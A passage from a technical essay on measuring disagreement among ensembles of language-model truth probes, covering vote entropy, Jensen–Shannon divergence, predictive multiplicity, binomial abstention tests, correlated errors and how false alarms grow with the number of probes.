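Here k is the size of the committee, c is the number of possible answers, V is the number of votes for an answer, and the sum runs over the answers. The score is 0 for a unanimous vote and, when there are two possible answers, 1 for an even split. With five candidates and two answers, a 4–1 vote scores 0.72 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.97. In one version of the method, the program requests a label whenever the score exceeds a threshold, and a disagreement flag works the same way. When there are only two answers, vote entropy always ranks statements in the same order as the minority vote, so for truth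 probes it has a more complicated formula but no added benefit.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan used an example with coloured coins to explain why they counted votes. Four models estimate the chance that a red coin lands heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. For a blue coin they give 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. The individual estimates are about equally uncertain for both coins, with an average entropy of 0.98 bits for red and 0.99 for blue. But the vote entropy is 0 for red and 1 for blue, because only the blue estimates lie on both sides of 0.5. More flips of the red coin would rarely change the best guess, heads, so a learner should flip the blue coin instead.

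The argument about the red coin doesn't apply to a flag, which marks statements for a person to check. No amount of data makes the next coin flip predictable, but a person who checks a statement can usually find out whether it is true. If four calibrated candidates gave a statement probabilities of 0.55 to 0.60 of being true, the reported answer would be wrong at least 40% of the time, so the statement would be well worth checking even though the vote is unanimous.

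The divergence entered active learning with McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*. Vote entropy gives a hesitant vote the same weight as a confident one. They instead measured how far each member's probabilities lay from the committee's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true-or-false statement, this is

pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/p̄) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄)).

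Averaging this distance over the candidates gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The terms in log pᵢ and log(1 − pᵢ) add up to minus the average entropy, and in the remaining terms the pᵢ average to p̄, which leaves the entropy of p̄. This form also shows how much each candidate contributes to the disagreement. In S3, the candidate that gives 0.12 accounts for 73% of the total.

McCallum and Nigam reported that their improved method needed less than two-thirds as many labelled examples as earlier versions of query by committee. The method also favoured documents that resembled many others, so the improvement can't be attributed to the divergence alone. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan thought it unclear whether the divergence had any advantage over vote entropy.

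In *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Melville, Yang and colleagues (2005) compared the divergence with a score based on variance. On 12 datasets with two classes, choosing examples by divergence gave significantly more accurate probabilities on nine and significantly less accurate ones on two. Earlier work by two of them had found the margin more effective when the aim was accurate verdicts. The margin is the difference between the committee's average probabilities for the two most likely answers. For a true-or-false statement it is |2p̄ − 1|, which measures how close the average is to 0.5, not how much the candidates differ. By that score S1 is the most doubtful of the four statements. The finding about the margin is a reason not to rely on disagreement alone, although it comes from picking useful training examples, which is a different task from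 finding wrong answers.

### Near-equal models that conflict

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with nearly equal performance make conflicting predictions about the same cases. Researchers who study it have faced the same choice between verdicts and probabilities.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would be arrested again. They took the most accurate linear classifier as the baseline and compared it with every linear classifier whose error rate was at most ε higher. They defined ambiguity as the share of cases in which at least one of these competing models reverses the baseline's prediction. This is the share that sign disagreement would flag if every competing model were a candidate. They defined discrepancy as the largest share of cases in which any single competing model reverses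 the baseline's prediction.

On one dataset of defendants, with ε set to one percentage point, Marx and colleagues searched the whole space of linear classifiers and found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. When they instead fitted 1,100 classifiers in the ordinary way, varying only the penalties on large weights, the figures were 10% and 7%. A collection of trained truth probes is more like those 1,100 classifiers than like the full search, so even if the probes agree, equally good probes that nobody has trained might still disagree.

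Marx and colleagues also proved that the rate at which two classifiers disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, because exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement. If two candidates differ on 30% of a new batch, their error rates there must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more of it. The bound is useful for truth probes because it doesn't require labels on the new batch.

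Sign disagreement misses a lot when people use the probabilities themselves. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case and perform almost equally well overall, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89. But for one case, the baseline model gives a risk of 9.3% and the other gives 40.0%, so sign disagreement is 0 and the probability gap is 0.307. A doctor might well treat a patient with a 40% risk differently from one with a 9% risk.

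They therefore defined two measures that use probabilities. The viable prediction range of a case x runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any competing model gives it:

V(x) = [min g(x), max g(x)],

where g ranges over all models whose performance is within ε of the baseline's. The width of this range is the probability gap, taken over every competing model instead of a few candidates. Ambiguity now means the share of cases for which max |g(x) − g₀(x)| ≥ δ, where g₀ is the baseline and δ is the smallest change that counts as a conflict.

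With ε set to 1%, measured on the training loss, and δ set to 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 35.3% on a breast cancer dataset, 95.8% on a sleep apnoea dataset and 51.4% on a rearrest dataset. A system that declined to answer whenever competing models conflicted in this way would leave these shares of cases unanswered.

The figures are so high partly because of how Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for conflict. For each person and each of a range of target probabilities, they trained a separate model that had to give that person at least (or at most) the target probability, and kept the model if its loss stayed within ε. Each competing model changed few estimates. On the apnoea data, no single model could move more than 1.2% of cases by 20 points, although 95.8% of cases could be moved that far by at least one model. Five ordinary truth probes would show far less conflict than this,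 but any score that depends on the most extreme of many candidates can be high even when each candidate changes few estimates.

Ambiguity compares each model with a baseline, whereas the gap compares the highest and lowest probabilities. If the baseline gives 0.50 and the others range from 0.35 to 0.65, the gap is 0.30 but no model is more than 0.15 from the baseline. The gap is between one and two times the largest distance from the baseline, so a gap threshold of 0.2 flags at least as many cases as ambiguity with δ = 0.2. The gap is the more natural choice for truth probes because there is usually no reason to treat one candidate as the baseline.

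On the breast cancer data, with ε set at 0.5% on AUROC, every case with a baseline risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous. This is partly because the squashing function is steepest in the middle. Adding 0.8 to the raw score raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.69, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. Other things being equal, the probability gap will therefore be widest on statements the candidates are already unsure about.

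Rashomon Capacity, a later measure from the same field, builds on the divergence. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) describes it as the channel capacity of the competing models' outputs, which is the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence that any weighting of the models can give. For S3, putting nearly all the weight on the candidates at 0.93 and 0.12 raises the divergence from 0.35 to 0.55 bits. Adding copies of the candidate at 0.90 would lower the equally weighted divergence but leave the capacity unchanged. The capacity therefore keeps near-duplicates from outweighing a single dissenting candidate, but so does the gap, which is much easier to compute and explain.

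### Testing whether a majority is large enough

A vote of 4 to 1 might reflect a real majority or just a lucky draw of candidates. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a binomial test to distinguish the two. The method trains the same kind of model many times with different random settings and counts the votes for the two most popular answers. The test then gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction. If this probability is at most 5%, the ensemble returns the more popular answer. Otherwise it abstains, which is equivalent to raising a flag.

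The test is demanding when there are few models:

- Five votes out of five have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the ensemble abstains.
- Nine out of ten have 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024 = 0.021, so it answers.
- Eight out of ten have 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 = 0.109, so it abstains.

An ensemble of five models can therefore never answer at the 5% level, and Black and colleagues recorded abstention rates of 100%. With six models, only a unanimous vote produces an answer. With ten models that differed in their random starting weights, the ensembles abstained on 29% of cases in a small credit dataset and on 3% to 6% in the six other datasets. With twenty models, these rates fell to 17% and 1% to 4%, respectively. No two of the ensembles they compared gave opposite answers to the same test case, whereas single models often did.

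Black and colleagues also prove that, for any given case, there is at most a 5% chance that the ensemble returns an answer other than the mode prediction, which is the answer most models would give if the random training could be repeated endlessly. The proof assumes that the models are drawn independently and at random from that training process. Ten truth probes picked from different layers, datasets and training methods are not a random sample of any definite population, so although a 9–1 vote among them may be encouraging, the 5% figure doesn't apply to it.

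The test suits CCS probes that differ only in their random starting weights, such as those in the Alice experiment of Farquhar and colleagues. Almost half of those probes predicted Alice's mistaken answer about companies. If the share is 45% for a given text about a company, ten random probes would split 9–1 or 10–0 only about 3% of the time, so the ensemble would correctly abstain the other 97% of the time. If 95% of training runs had instead produced probes that predict Alice's opinion, the ensemble would return her wrong answer about 91% of the time. The guarantee would still hold, because it concerns what most probes predict rather than what is true.

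Black and colleagues' results show how large this difference can be. On one of their datasets, which concerned doses of the anti-clotting drug warfarin, ordinary ensembles of twenty models were right on 68.8% of cases. The selective ensembles abstained on 3.1% of cases and were right on about 69.1% of the rest. Abstaining caught only about 4% of the errors, because the models were wrong together on nearly all the others.

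### When the verdicts agree

Sign disagreement misses errors that the probes share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of language models with a truth probe on each. On average, both probes in a pair accepted the same 9.1% of false claims. The figure was 13.3% for the models' text answers. For one type of probe, the correlation between the two probes' errors averaged 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they didn't. This suggests that candidates reading the same model may share even more errors.

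Gorbett and colleagues then looked for signs of error among the claims that both probes accepted. One simple score, the confidence of the less confident probe, needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. For logistic probes, it picked out the false claims with an AUROC of 0.77. The best detector trained on further labels reached 0.82, and performance fell to 0.64–0.66 on datasets unlike the training data. In the table, the least confident candidate gives S2 a probability of 0.60 and S4 a probability of 0.93, so these results are a reason to check S2 first, even though the verdicts on both are unanimous.

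Another check compares each candidate's verdicts on opposite claims. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one was true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If all the candidates accept both claims, one of the answers must be wrong, even though the disagreement score is zero for each claim. The check exposed between 5% and 77% of the false claims that both probes accepted, depending on the kind of probe and its training. It works poorly for probes trained on both halves of such pairs, because they learn to give opposite answers. When these probes are wrong, they tend to accept the false claim and reject the true one, which leaves no contradiction to detect.

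One could also test whether a verdict stays the same when the input changes slightly. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, add random noise to a model's internal representation of the input and measure how much the prediction moves. They combine this with the ensemble's margin to decide which predictions a person should review. In their tests on text and tabular data, far fewer errors went unchecked with ensembles than with single models, with a moderate increase in reviews.

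For linear truth probes, though, the noise test adds little. Adding noise e to the activations changes a probe's raw score by w·e, and the likely size of this change is the same for every statement. The probability moves more for some statements only because the squashing function is steepest where the probability is near 0.5. So the test again measures how close a probability is to 0.5, which is visible without any noise.

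### Choosing a measure

If the candidates have the right orientation and sensible zero points but no trustworthy probabilities, only their verdicts are comparable. With only a few candidates, sign disagreement is the best choice, because it guarantees that an error goes unflagged only when every candidate is wrong. With dozens, a single weak probe can cause too many false alarms, so a threshold on the minority vote is more practical, though it loses the guarantee because a good candidate may be outvoted. If the candidates are random repeats of one training procedure and there are at least six, the binomial test gives a principled threshold for the vote.

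Calibrated probabilities allow a combined rule that raises the flag if the candidates' verdicts differ and the gap between their probabilities is at least some minimum. With a minimum of 0.2, the rule flags only S3. It ignores S1, where the candidates barely differ, and S2, where they agree on the verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on truth probes, but some of its properties follow from arithmetic.

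The minimum gap should be larger than the error in the probabilities. With 100 labels, each probability near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.05 after Platt scaling. If two candidates' calibration errors are independent, the difference between their probabilities has a standard error of about 0.07, which is as large as the gap in S1. A minimum of about 0.15 would exclude most disagreements caused by calibration error alone. Candidates calibrated on the same labelled statements share some of their error, so a somewhat smaller minimum may be enough.

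The combined rule weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. Suppose one candidate is right on 99% of statements and the minimum gap is 0.2. If this candidate is right and the reported answer is wrong, some other candidate must be on the opposite side of 0.5. The gap can then be below 0.2 only if the accurate candidate's probability is within 0.2 of 0.5. If that is true of 3% of statements, the combined rule misses errors on at most 1% + 3% = 4% of statements, compared with at most 1% for plain sign disagreement.

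Requiring both sides to be confident, for example one candidate giving at least 0.6 and another at most 0.4, would be a mistake because the rule would miss some wrong answers. If the good candidate gives a true statement 0.95 and all the others give it 0.45, the reported answer is "false" and the stricter rule raises no flag. The combined rule does raise one, because the gap is 0.50.

The combined rule should not be the only safeguard, because it doesn't flag S1, where the answer is little better than a guess. Whenever the verdicts differ but the gap is below 0.2, every candidate's probability is within 0.2 of 0.5, so confidence is always low. The rule therefore suits a system that can also answer "unsure" when the average probability is close to 0.5, which lets users see whether the candidates conflict or are all uncertain. In a system that must always answer "true" or "false", flagging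 every sign disagreement is safer, and unanimous answers with an average near 0.5 should also be checked.

Some users act on a cut-off other than 0.5. A publisher might print a claim without checking it only if its probability of being true is at least 0.8. Candidates then conflict when their probabilities fall on different sides of 0.8, as they do for S2, which one candidate gives 0.60 and the others give 0.88 or more. When people use the probability itself, as in the medical examples, the gap is the simplest measure and is easy to interpret. The standard deviation is less sensitive than the gap to one bad candidate. The divergence is worth its extra complexity mainly when differences like that between a 1% and a 5% chance of error matter and there are enough labels to calibrate the candidates that finely.

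Finally, someone may have time to check only a fixed number of statements, such as the 100 most doubtful out of 1,000. Verdicts alone can't rank them, because five candidates can only produce a minority of 0, 1 or 2 votes, and hundreds of statements will tie. A workable order puts the statements with split verdicts first, sorted from the largest probability gap to the smallest. The unanimous statements follow, starting with those whose least confident candidate is closest to 0.5. This gives the order S3, S1, S2, S4.

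## How false alarms grow with the number of candidates

The four statements above had five candidates each. Adding more candidates makes sign disagreement more common, even if the new ones are just as accurate, because each makes its own errors and a single differing sign is enough to count as disagreement.

### Independent errors

Suppose each of N candidates is wrong on a share e of statements, and their errors are independent. The verdicts are unanimous if all N candidates are right, which has probability (1 − e)ᴺ, or if all N are wrong, which has probability eᴺ. The chance of a split is therefore

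1 − (1 − e)ᴺ − eᴺ.

The table uses a 5% error rate. Both columns show shares of all statements, and a tied vote counts as wrong half the time.

| Candidates | Verdicts split | Verdicts split and reported answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 64.2% | under 0.001% |

With two candidates, every disagreement is a tie, so half of the flags fall on wrong answers. With five candidates, only about one flag in 200 falls on a wrong answer, and with ten, only about one in 12,000. Almost all the other flags fall on right answers that one or two candidates misclassified.

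Real candidates have different error rates, so (1 − e)ᴺ must be replaced by the product of each candidate's chance of being right. If nine candidates have 2% error rates and a tenth has 30%, they disagree on 42% of statements, about as often as ten candidates with 5% error rates. Without the tenth, they disagree on 17%.

If each of k independent tests has a false-alarm rate α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, which statisticians call the familywise error rate. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) discusses it for genetics, where one study may test a million variants. To keep the familywise rate at 5% with ten candidates, each can have a false-alarm rate of at most 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%. Few truth probes are that accurate except on easy facts, so one can't rely on better probes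 to solve the problem.

### Correlated errors

If N candidates are each wrong on a fraction e of statements, the split rate lies between zero and N × e (or 100%, if that is smaller), however their errors are related. For example, ten candidates that are each wrong on 5% of statements never split if they are all wrong on the same 5%, and split on 50% if no two are ever wrong on the same statement. When error rates differ, the lower limit is the highest rate minus the lowest. A candidate that is wrong on 12% of statements must disagree with one that is wrong on 2% at least 10% of the time.

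The 40% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the upper limit, and the rate for real candidates is likely to be well below it, because even people and programs that work separately tend to fail on the same cases. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs failed together more often than chance would allow. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Over a million test inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Hard or badly worded statements could have the same effect on truth probes.

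Gorbett and colleagues found that truth probes on different language models make some of the same errors. The correlation between their errors was higher for logistic probes than for mass-mean ones, averaging 0.42 within a model family and 0.35 across families. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Training the two probes on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by 0.04 for logistic probes and not at all for mass-mean probes. So giving each candidate its own training examples probably won't make their errors independent.

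For two candidates with the same error rate and an error correlation of ρ, the split rate is exactly

2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

When two candidates each have an error rate of e = 5%, a correlation of 0.4 between their errors reduces the chance that they disagree from 9.5% to 5.7%. With more than two candidates, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate this chance, and a model of how the errors arise is also needed.

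In a simple model, one random draw decides whether every candidate is right or wrong on half of all statements. On the other half, each candidate gets its own draw. The candidates can split only when they have separate draws, so every split rate in the first table is halved, and the ten-candidate figure falls from 40% to 20%. The correlation between any two candidates' errors is 0.5. But on 2.5% of statements, all ten candidates are wrong and no flag appears.

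*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studied stock predictions by three language models, uses a different statistical model. Each case has its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1), and the language models err independently once the difficulty is fixed. The paper notes that correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three are correct. The next table shows the same for ten candidates. All three rows assume a 5% error rate, and the lower two both have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

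| How ten candidates err | Verdicts split | Split and reported answer wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40.1% | 0.003% | almost never |
| One shared draw in half of cases | 20.1% | 0.002% | 2.5% |
| Difficulty varies by case | 13.2% | 3.3% | 0.6% |

The flag is much more useful if statements vary in difficulty. It goes up less often than under the shared-draw model, a quarter of its alarms fall on wrong answers, and it misses far fewer errors. On a hard statement, some candidates are likely to be right while most are wrong. This almost never happens in the shared-draw model, so the flag mostly marks right answers and misses the errors that matter. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes a third model for language models' errors, in which each language model's score combines shared noise with noise of its own. With the same error rate and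 correlation, it gives a split rate of about 14%, close to the result for varying difficulty.

### The effective number of candidates

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would raise as many false alarms as the correlated ones in hand. When nearly all flags are false alarms, it can be calculated from the split rate F:

N_eff ≈ ln(1 − F)/ln(1 − e).

In the shared-draw model, ten candidates have F = 20.1%, which gives an effective number of 4.4 independent candidates. Xu, Tachmazidou and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, use the same kind of definition for overlapping genetic tests. They estimated the number partly by simulation, generating a thousand sets of traits unrelated to any gene, running every test on each set, and recording the most extreme result from each.

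The split rate for truth probes is easy to measure by running all the candidates on a thousand or more unlabelled statements and counting how often they split. If the true rate is 20%, the estimate from a thousand statements has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

The error rate is harder to estimate because doing so requires labels. With 100 trusted labels and ten candidates like those in the shared-draw model, the average error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is enough to move the effective number anywhere from 3.3 to 6.5.

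Estimating the error rate from unlabelled statements as well can make it too low when candidates share errors. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes formulas that recover classifiers' accuracies from how often pairs of them agree, if their errors are independent. In the shared-draw model, pairs disagree on 4.75% of statements. Independent candidates would disagree that often if each were wrong on 2.4%, so the formulas would give an error rate of 2.4% instead of 5%, and the effective number would come out at about nine instead of 4.4. The formulas treat errors that all the candidates share as right answers, because those errors cause no disagreement.

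Another mistake is to use the correlation between the candidates' verdicts instead of the correlation between their errors. Accurate candidates give similar verdicts because they track the same facts. If half of the statements are true, the verdicts of two 95%-accurate candidates with independent errors have a correlation of 0.81.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models vote on whether software packages involved cryptography. The number of "yes" votes per package varied about three times as much as it would for independent votes, so the paper concluded that the five models were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. But some packages really do involve cryptography and others don't. That difference alone makes the votes vary together, so this method would count five flawless models as a single evaluation.

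Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did use errors. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For nine judges this gives 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar judges can't raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items. Given their individual accuracies, we would expect about 29 such items if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, while independence predicts 99.99%.

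Kish's formula measures how precise an average of correlated votes is, and it can badly understate false alarms. The ten candidates in the shared-draw model count as 1.8 independent ones under this formula, which would split on about 8% of statements, but the ten split on 20%. For Kohli's judges, Kish's figure is closer to the number of independent judges that would split equally often. Those judges were all right or all wrong on 34% of items, which matches about three independent judges.

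Formulas from genetics err in the other direction. Cinar and Viechtbauer compare four that use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variation the tests share. Ten candidates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 would count as 6 to 10 independent ones, depending on the formula. Splits are easy to count, so there is little reason to infer their number from correlations.

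The effective number is more useful for judging whether extra candidates add anything. One can measure the split rate for random subsets of two, five, ten and more candidates and see whether it levels off. In the shared-draw model, the effective number rises from 4.4 for ten candidates to 7.5 for twenty, and cannot exceed 13.5. *Extending effective multiplicity for independent designs in multichannel fNIRS studies* found, in a simulation based on brain-imaging data, that the effective number of tests levelled off near 24 for 44 channels.

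The same count would help settle whether Roger's twenty orthogonal probes use different information. In the comments on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, one reader suggested combining all twenty because they expected the probes to use roughly uncorrelated information. Roger doubted that this would help much and invited the reader to try it. If each probe were 92% accurate and their errors were independent, the twenty would split on 81% of statements. They would hardly ever split if they were functionally equivalent, as Burns suspected.

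### Why the probability gap widens

The probability gap also grows with the number of candidates, since every new one has a chance of giving the highest or lowest value so far. Suppose the candidates would all give a statement the same score if it weren't for noise, and that the noise is normal, independent and equally large for each. The average gap between the highest and lowest of N scores, in standard deviations of the noise, is then

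∫ [1 − (1 − Φ(x))ᴺ − Φ(x)ᴺ] dx,

where Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x. The formula appears in SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of statistical software documentation, because factories use it to monitor how much their products vary. The expression in brackets is the unanimity formula with Φ(x) in place of e. It gives the chance that the scores fall on both sides of a cut-off at x, and adding this up over every possible cut-off gives the width of the gap.

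The table lists the average gap and the cut-off that noise alone exceeds 5% of the time. Quality America's *control chart constants* gives the average gaps, and a University of Washington table gives the cut-offs for up to ten scores.

| Candidates | Average gap | Cut-off for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 4.47 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 5.01 |

When probabilities are calibrated on 100 labels and have independent standard errors of 0.05, keeping the false-alarm rate constant requires a minimum gap of about 0.14 for two candidates, 0.22 for ten and 0.25 for twenty. A minimum of 0.15 therefore works for a pair but is too low for a larger set.

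With a higher cut-off, a real difference must be larger to raise the flag. If one candidate's true score differs from all the others', the difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations with two candidates, 3.0 with ten and 3.2 with twenty to raise the flag half the time. This increase is much smaller than the rise in the cut-off. With twenty candidates, the most extreme of the other nineteen on the opposite side from the differing candidate usually lies about 1.8 standard deviations from the average, and that distance counts towards the gap between the two.

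Correlation helps here too. In the common-noise model, candidate j's score is

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is the noise they share and ξ_j is the candidate's own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it cancels out of the gap, and both the average gap and the cut-off shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, ten candidates have an average gap of 2.18 standard deviations, which is what four or five independent ones would have. As with verdicts, the gap is no wider when a shared error moves all the candidates to the wrong side.

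### Three ways to hold false alarms down

OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* gives the example of twelve groups with identical true averages. If each of the 66 pairs is tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false difference is about 70%. The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted overall false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Ten candidates form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs, so to keep the overall rate at 5%, a pair is flagged only if noise would produce a difference that large no more than 0.11% of the time.

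Cinar and Viechtbauer point out that, contrary to a common belief, Bonferroni's guarantee does not require the comparisons to be independent. However, its cut-off can be higher than necessary. The difference is small for independent noise. The Bonferroni cut-off is 4.61 standard deviations for ten candidates, where 4.47 would be enough, and 5.16 for twenty, where 5.01 would be enough. The difference becomes large if the candidates' noise is correlated and one calculates the cut-off from each candidate's own spread. At a correlation of 0.5, a cut-off of 3.16 would be enough for ten candidates, but the Bonferroni cut-off would still be 4.61.

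The correction works by requiring a larger difference between two probabilities. It doesn't help with verdicts, because two verdicts either differ or don't, which leaves no cut-off to raise.

A better remedy for gaps is to treat all the candidates as one test and put a single threshold on the combined disagreement score. Statisticians comparing group averages do this with Tukey's method, which sets its cut-off from the distribution of the difference between the largest and smallest averages. A threshold chosen from the scores of statements whose reported answers are known to be right accounts for the number of candidates and their correlation, without any estimate of the effective number. But it is valid only for that set of candidates and has to be chosen again if more are added.

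For verdicts, one can require at least two candidates on the losing side before raising the flag. With independent errors, the chance that two or more candidates are wrong is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ − Ne(1 − e)ᴺ⁻¹.

Ron and colleagues use a version of this formula to predict how often programs fail together. For a set of candidates, the formula gives almost exactly the flag rate, since the cases in which most candidates are wrong add almost nothing. At e = 5%, the two-dissenter rule cuts the rate for ten candidates from 40% to 8.6%. Under the same rule, the rate is 2.3% for five candidates and 26% for twenty. Keeping the rate below 5% would require three dissenters out of ten and four out of twenty. Cinar and Viechtbauer describe the same idea as a binomial test, which checks whether more tests have come out positive than chance would explain.

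Correlated errors weaken the rule because the probes then tend to make mistakes on the same statements. In the model where difficulty varies by case, the unanimity rule flags 13.2% of statements and the two-dissenter rule flags 8.3%, almost the same as with independent errors.

The two-dissenter rule's main drawback is that a truthful candidate has no effect when it dissents alone. Suppose nine of ten candidates track a popular opinion and are all wrong on the same 40 statements out of 1,000, while the tenth is right on 99% of statements. The unanimity rule flags about 50 statements, including the 40 that the nine get wrong, while the two-dissenter rule flags none. One good candidate is therefore no longer enough to guarantee a limit on misses, and a second would have to dissent on the same statements to restore that guarantee. Removing near-duplicates can make this worse if it removes the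 copy that would have supplied the second dissenting vote.

Requiring agreement before acting has a similar drawback in other settings. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used several classifiers, all built on the same AI model, to pick out members of the public among speakers at city council meetings. Accepting only speakers that two classifiers agreed on gave the highest precision (93% of those accepted were members of the public), but accepting speakers that either of two classifiers picked gave the highest recall (85% of members of the public were found).

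The two-dissenter rule is most effective when candidates make independent errors, but a flag is then least necessary. If ten candidates make independent errors on 5% of statements, their majority is wrong about three times in 100,000, so one could trust it without a flag. Wrong majorities become common when candidates share errors. The unanimity rule then raises fewer false alarms, and the one candidate that doesn't share the error may be the only warning. The split rate on unlabelled statements is therefore worth measuring before adopting the two-dissenter rule. If ten candidates split on 10% of statements instead of 40%, someone may well have time to check every split.

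### Scores that stay level

Some disagreement scores hardly grow with the number of candidates. If errors are independent and e is 5%, the average disagreement over all pairs of candidates is 9.5% for any N, and the average minority vote stays close to 5%. With a fixed threshold on the minority vote, false alarms become rarer as candidates are added. Flagging every statement with a minority vote of at least 20% flags 22.6% of statements with five candidates, 8.6% with ten and 1.6% with twenty.

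The standard deviation grows a little at first and then levels off. In the noise model above, it averages 0.84 times the true noise for five candidates, 0.92 for ten and 0.96 for twenty. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N in the variance removes most of this growth. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also levels off, because it is computed from averages. Like the gap, the confidence of the least confident candidate depends on an extreme value, so a threshold on it will flag more statements as the set grows.

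Some scores stay level as the set grows because each candidate counts for less, including a lone truthful one. Suppose one candidate gives a statement a probability of 0.12 and all the others give it 0.90. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.78 regardless of the number of candidates, but the standard deviation falls from 0.31 with five candidates to 0.23 with ten and 0.17 with twenty. A standard deviation threshold of 0.2 would therefore catch this dissent in a set of ten but miss it in a set of twenty.

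## Which candidates should count

Pruning means removing a candidate before its output can affect the flag. It is the most direct way to reduce false alarms, because every extra candidate adds its own errors. But it can also remove the only candidate that would have disagreed with a wrong answer, and nobody would notice, because a removed candidate raises no flags.

### The case for pruning and the case against

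Suppose nine candidates always give the same verdict and are wrong on 4% of statements, while a tenth gives random verdicts. The tenth disagrees with the others about half the time, so flagging every disagreement marks about 500 statements in 1,000. This catches 20 of the 40 wrong answers and raises 480 false alarms. Flagging 500 statements at random would do just as well, so removing the random candidate avoids 480 unnecessary checks without losing any useful information. Making the other candidates more accurate wouldn't help, because in the unanimity formula a candidate with a 50% error rate keeps the split rate at 50% or higher.

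The case against pruning is that trusted labels can be wrong. Suppose people label 60 statements and get three of them wrong because they share a misconception. A candidate that tracks what these people believe matches all 60 labels and scores 100%. A candidate that tracks the truth contradicts the three wrong labels and scores 95%. A rule that keeps only candidates scoring at least 97%, or only the best one, keeps the first and removes the second. If the other remaining candidates also track the labellers' beliefs, they will all agree wherever the misconception applies, and no flag will be raised there. Burns drew this distinction between what is true and what a human would say is true.

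The easiest protection is to recheck every label that an otherwise accurate candidate contradicts. In the example, someone would look up three statements or ask a person who hasn't seen the original labels. If the recheck corrects all three, the truthful candidate scores 100% and the imitator 95%. Asking another person won't correct the labels if that person shares the misconception.

A cutoff can also allow for wrong labels. If a probe's accuracy is a, a share η of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, the probe's expected score is

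a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

When 5% of labels are wrong, a probe that is 95% accurate matches only 90.5% of them on average. Keeping only probes that match at least 50 of 60 labels would retain such a probe 97.5% of the time, but it would also retain about 16% of probes that are 80% accurate.

### Weak, duplicate and spurious candidates

Candidates can harm the flag in different ways, and a test that exposes one kind of bad candidate can miss another.

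| Kind of candidate | Harm | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: often wrong on every kind of statement | Many false alarms | Accuracy on trusted labels that played no part in training |
| Duplicate: repeats another candidate's verdicts | Extra votes for one opinion | Agreement on unlabelled statements |
| Spurious: tracks something that usually goes with the truth | False alarms when it dissents, misses when it belongs to the majority | Accuracy on statements where that other thing and the truth differ |

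Even a weak candidate should beat randomly chosen directions on the same statements. Roger's random probes averaged about 75% on some easy datasets, so a score of 75% on those datasets is no reason to keep a candidate.

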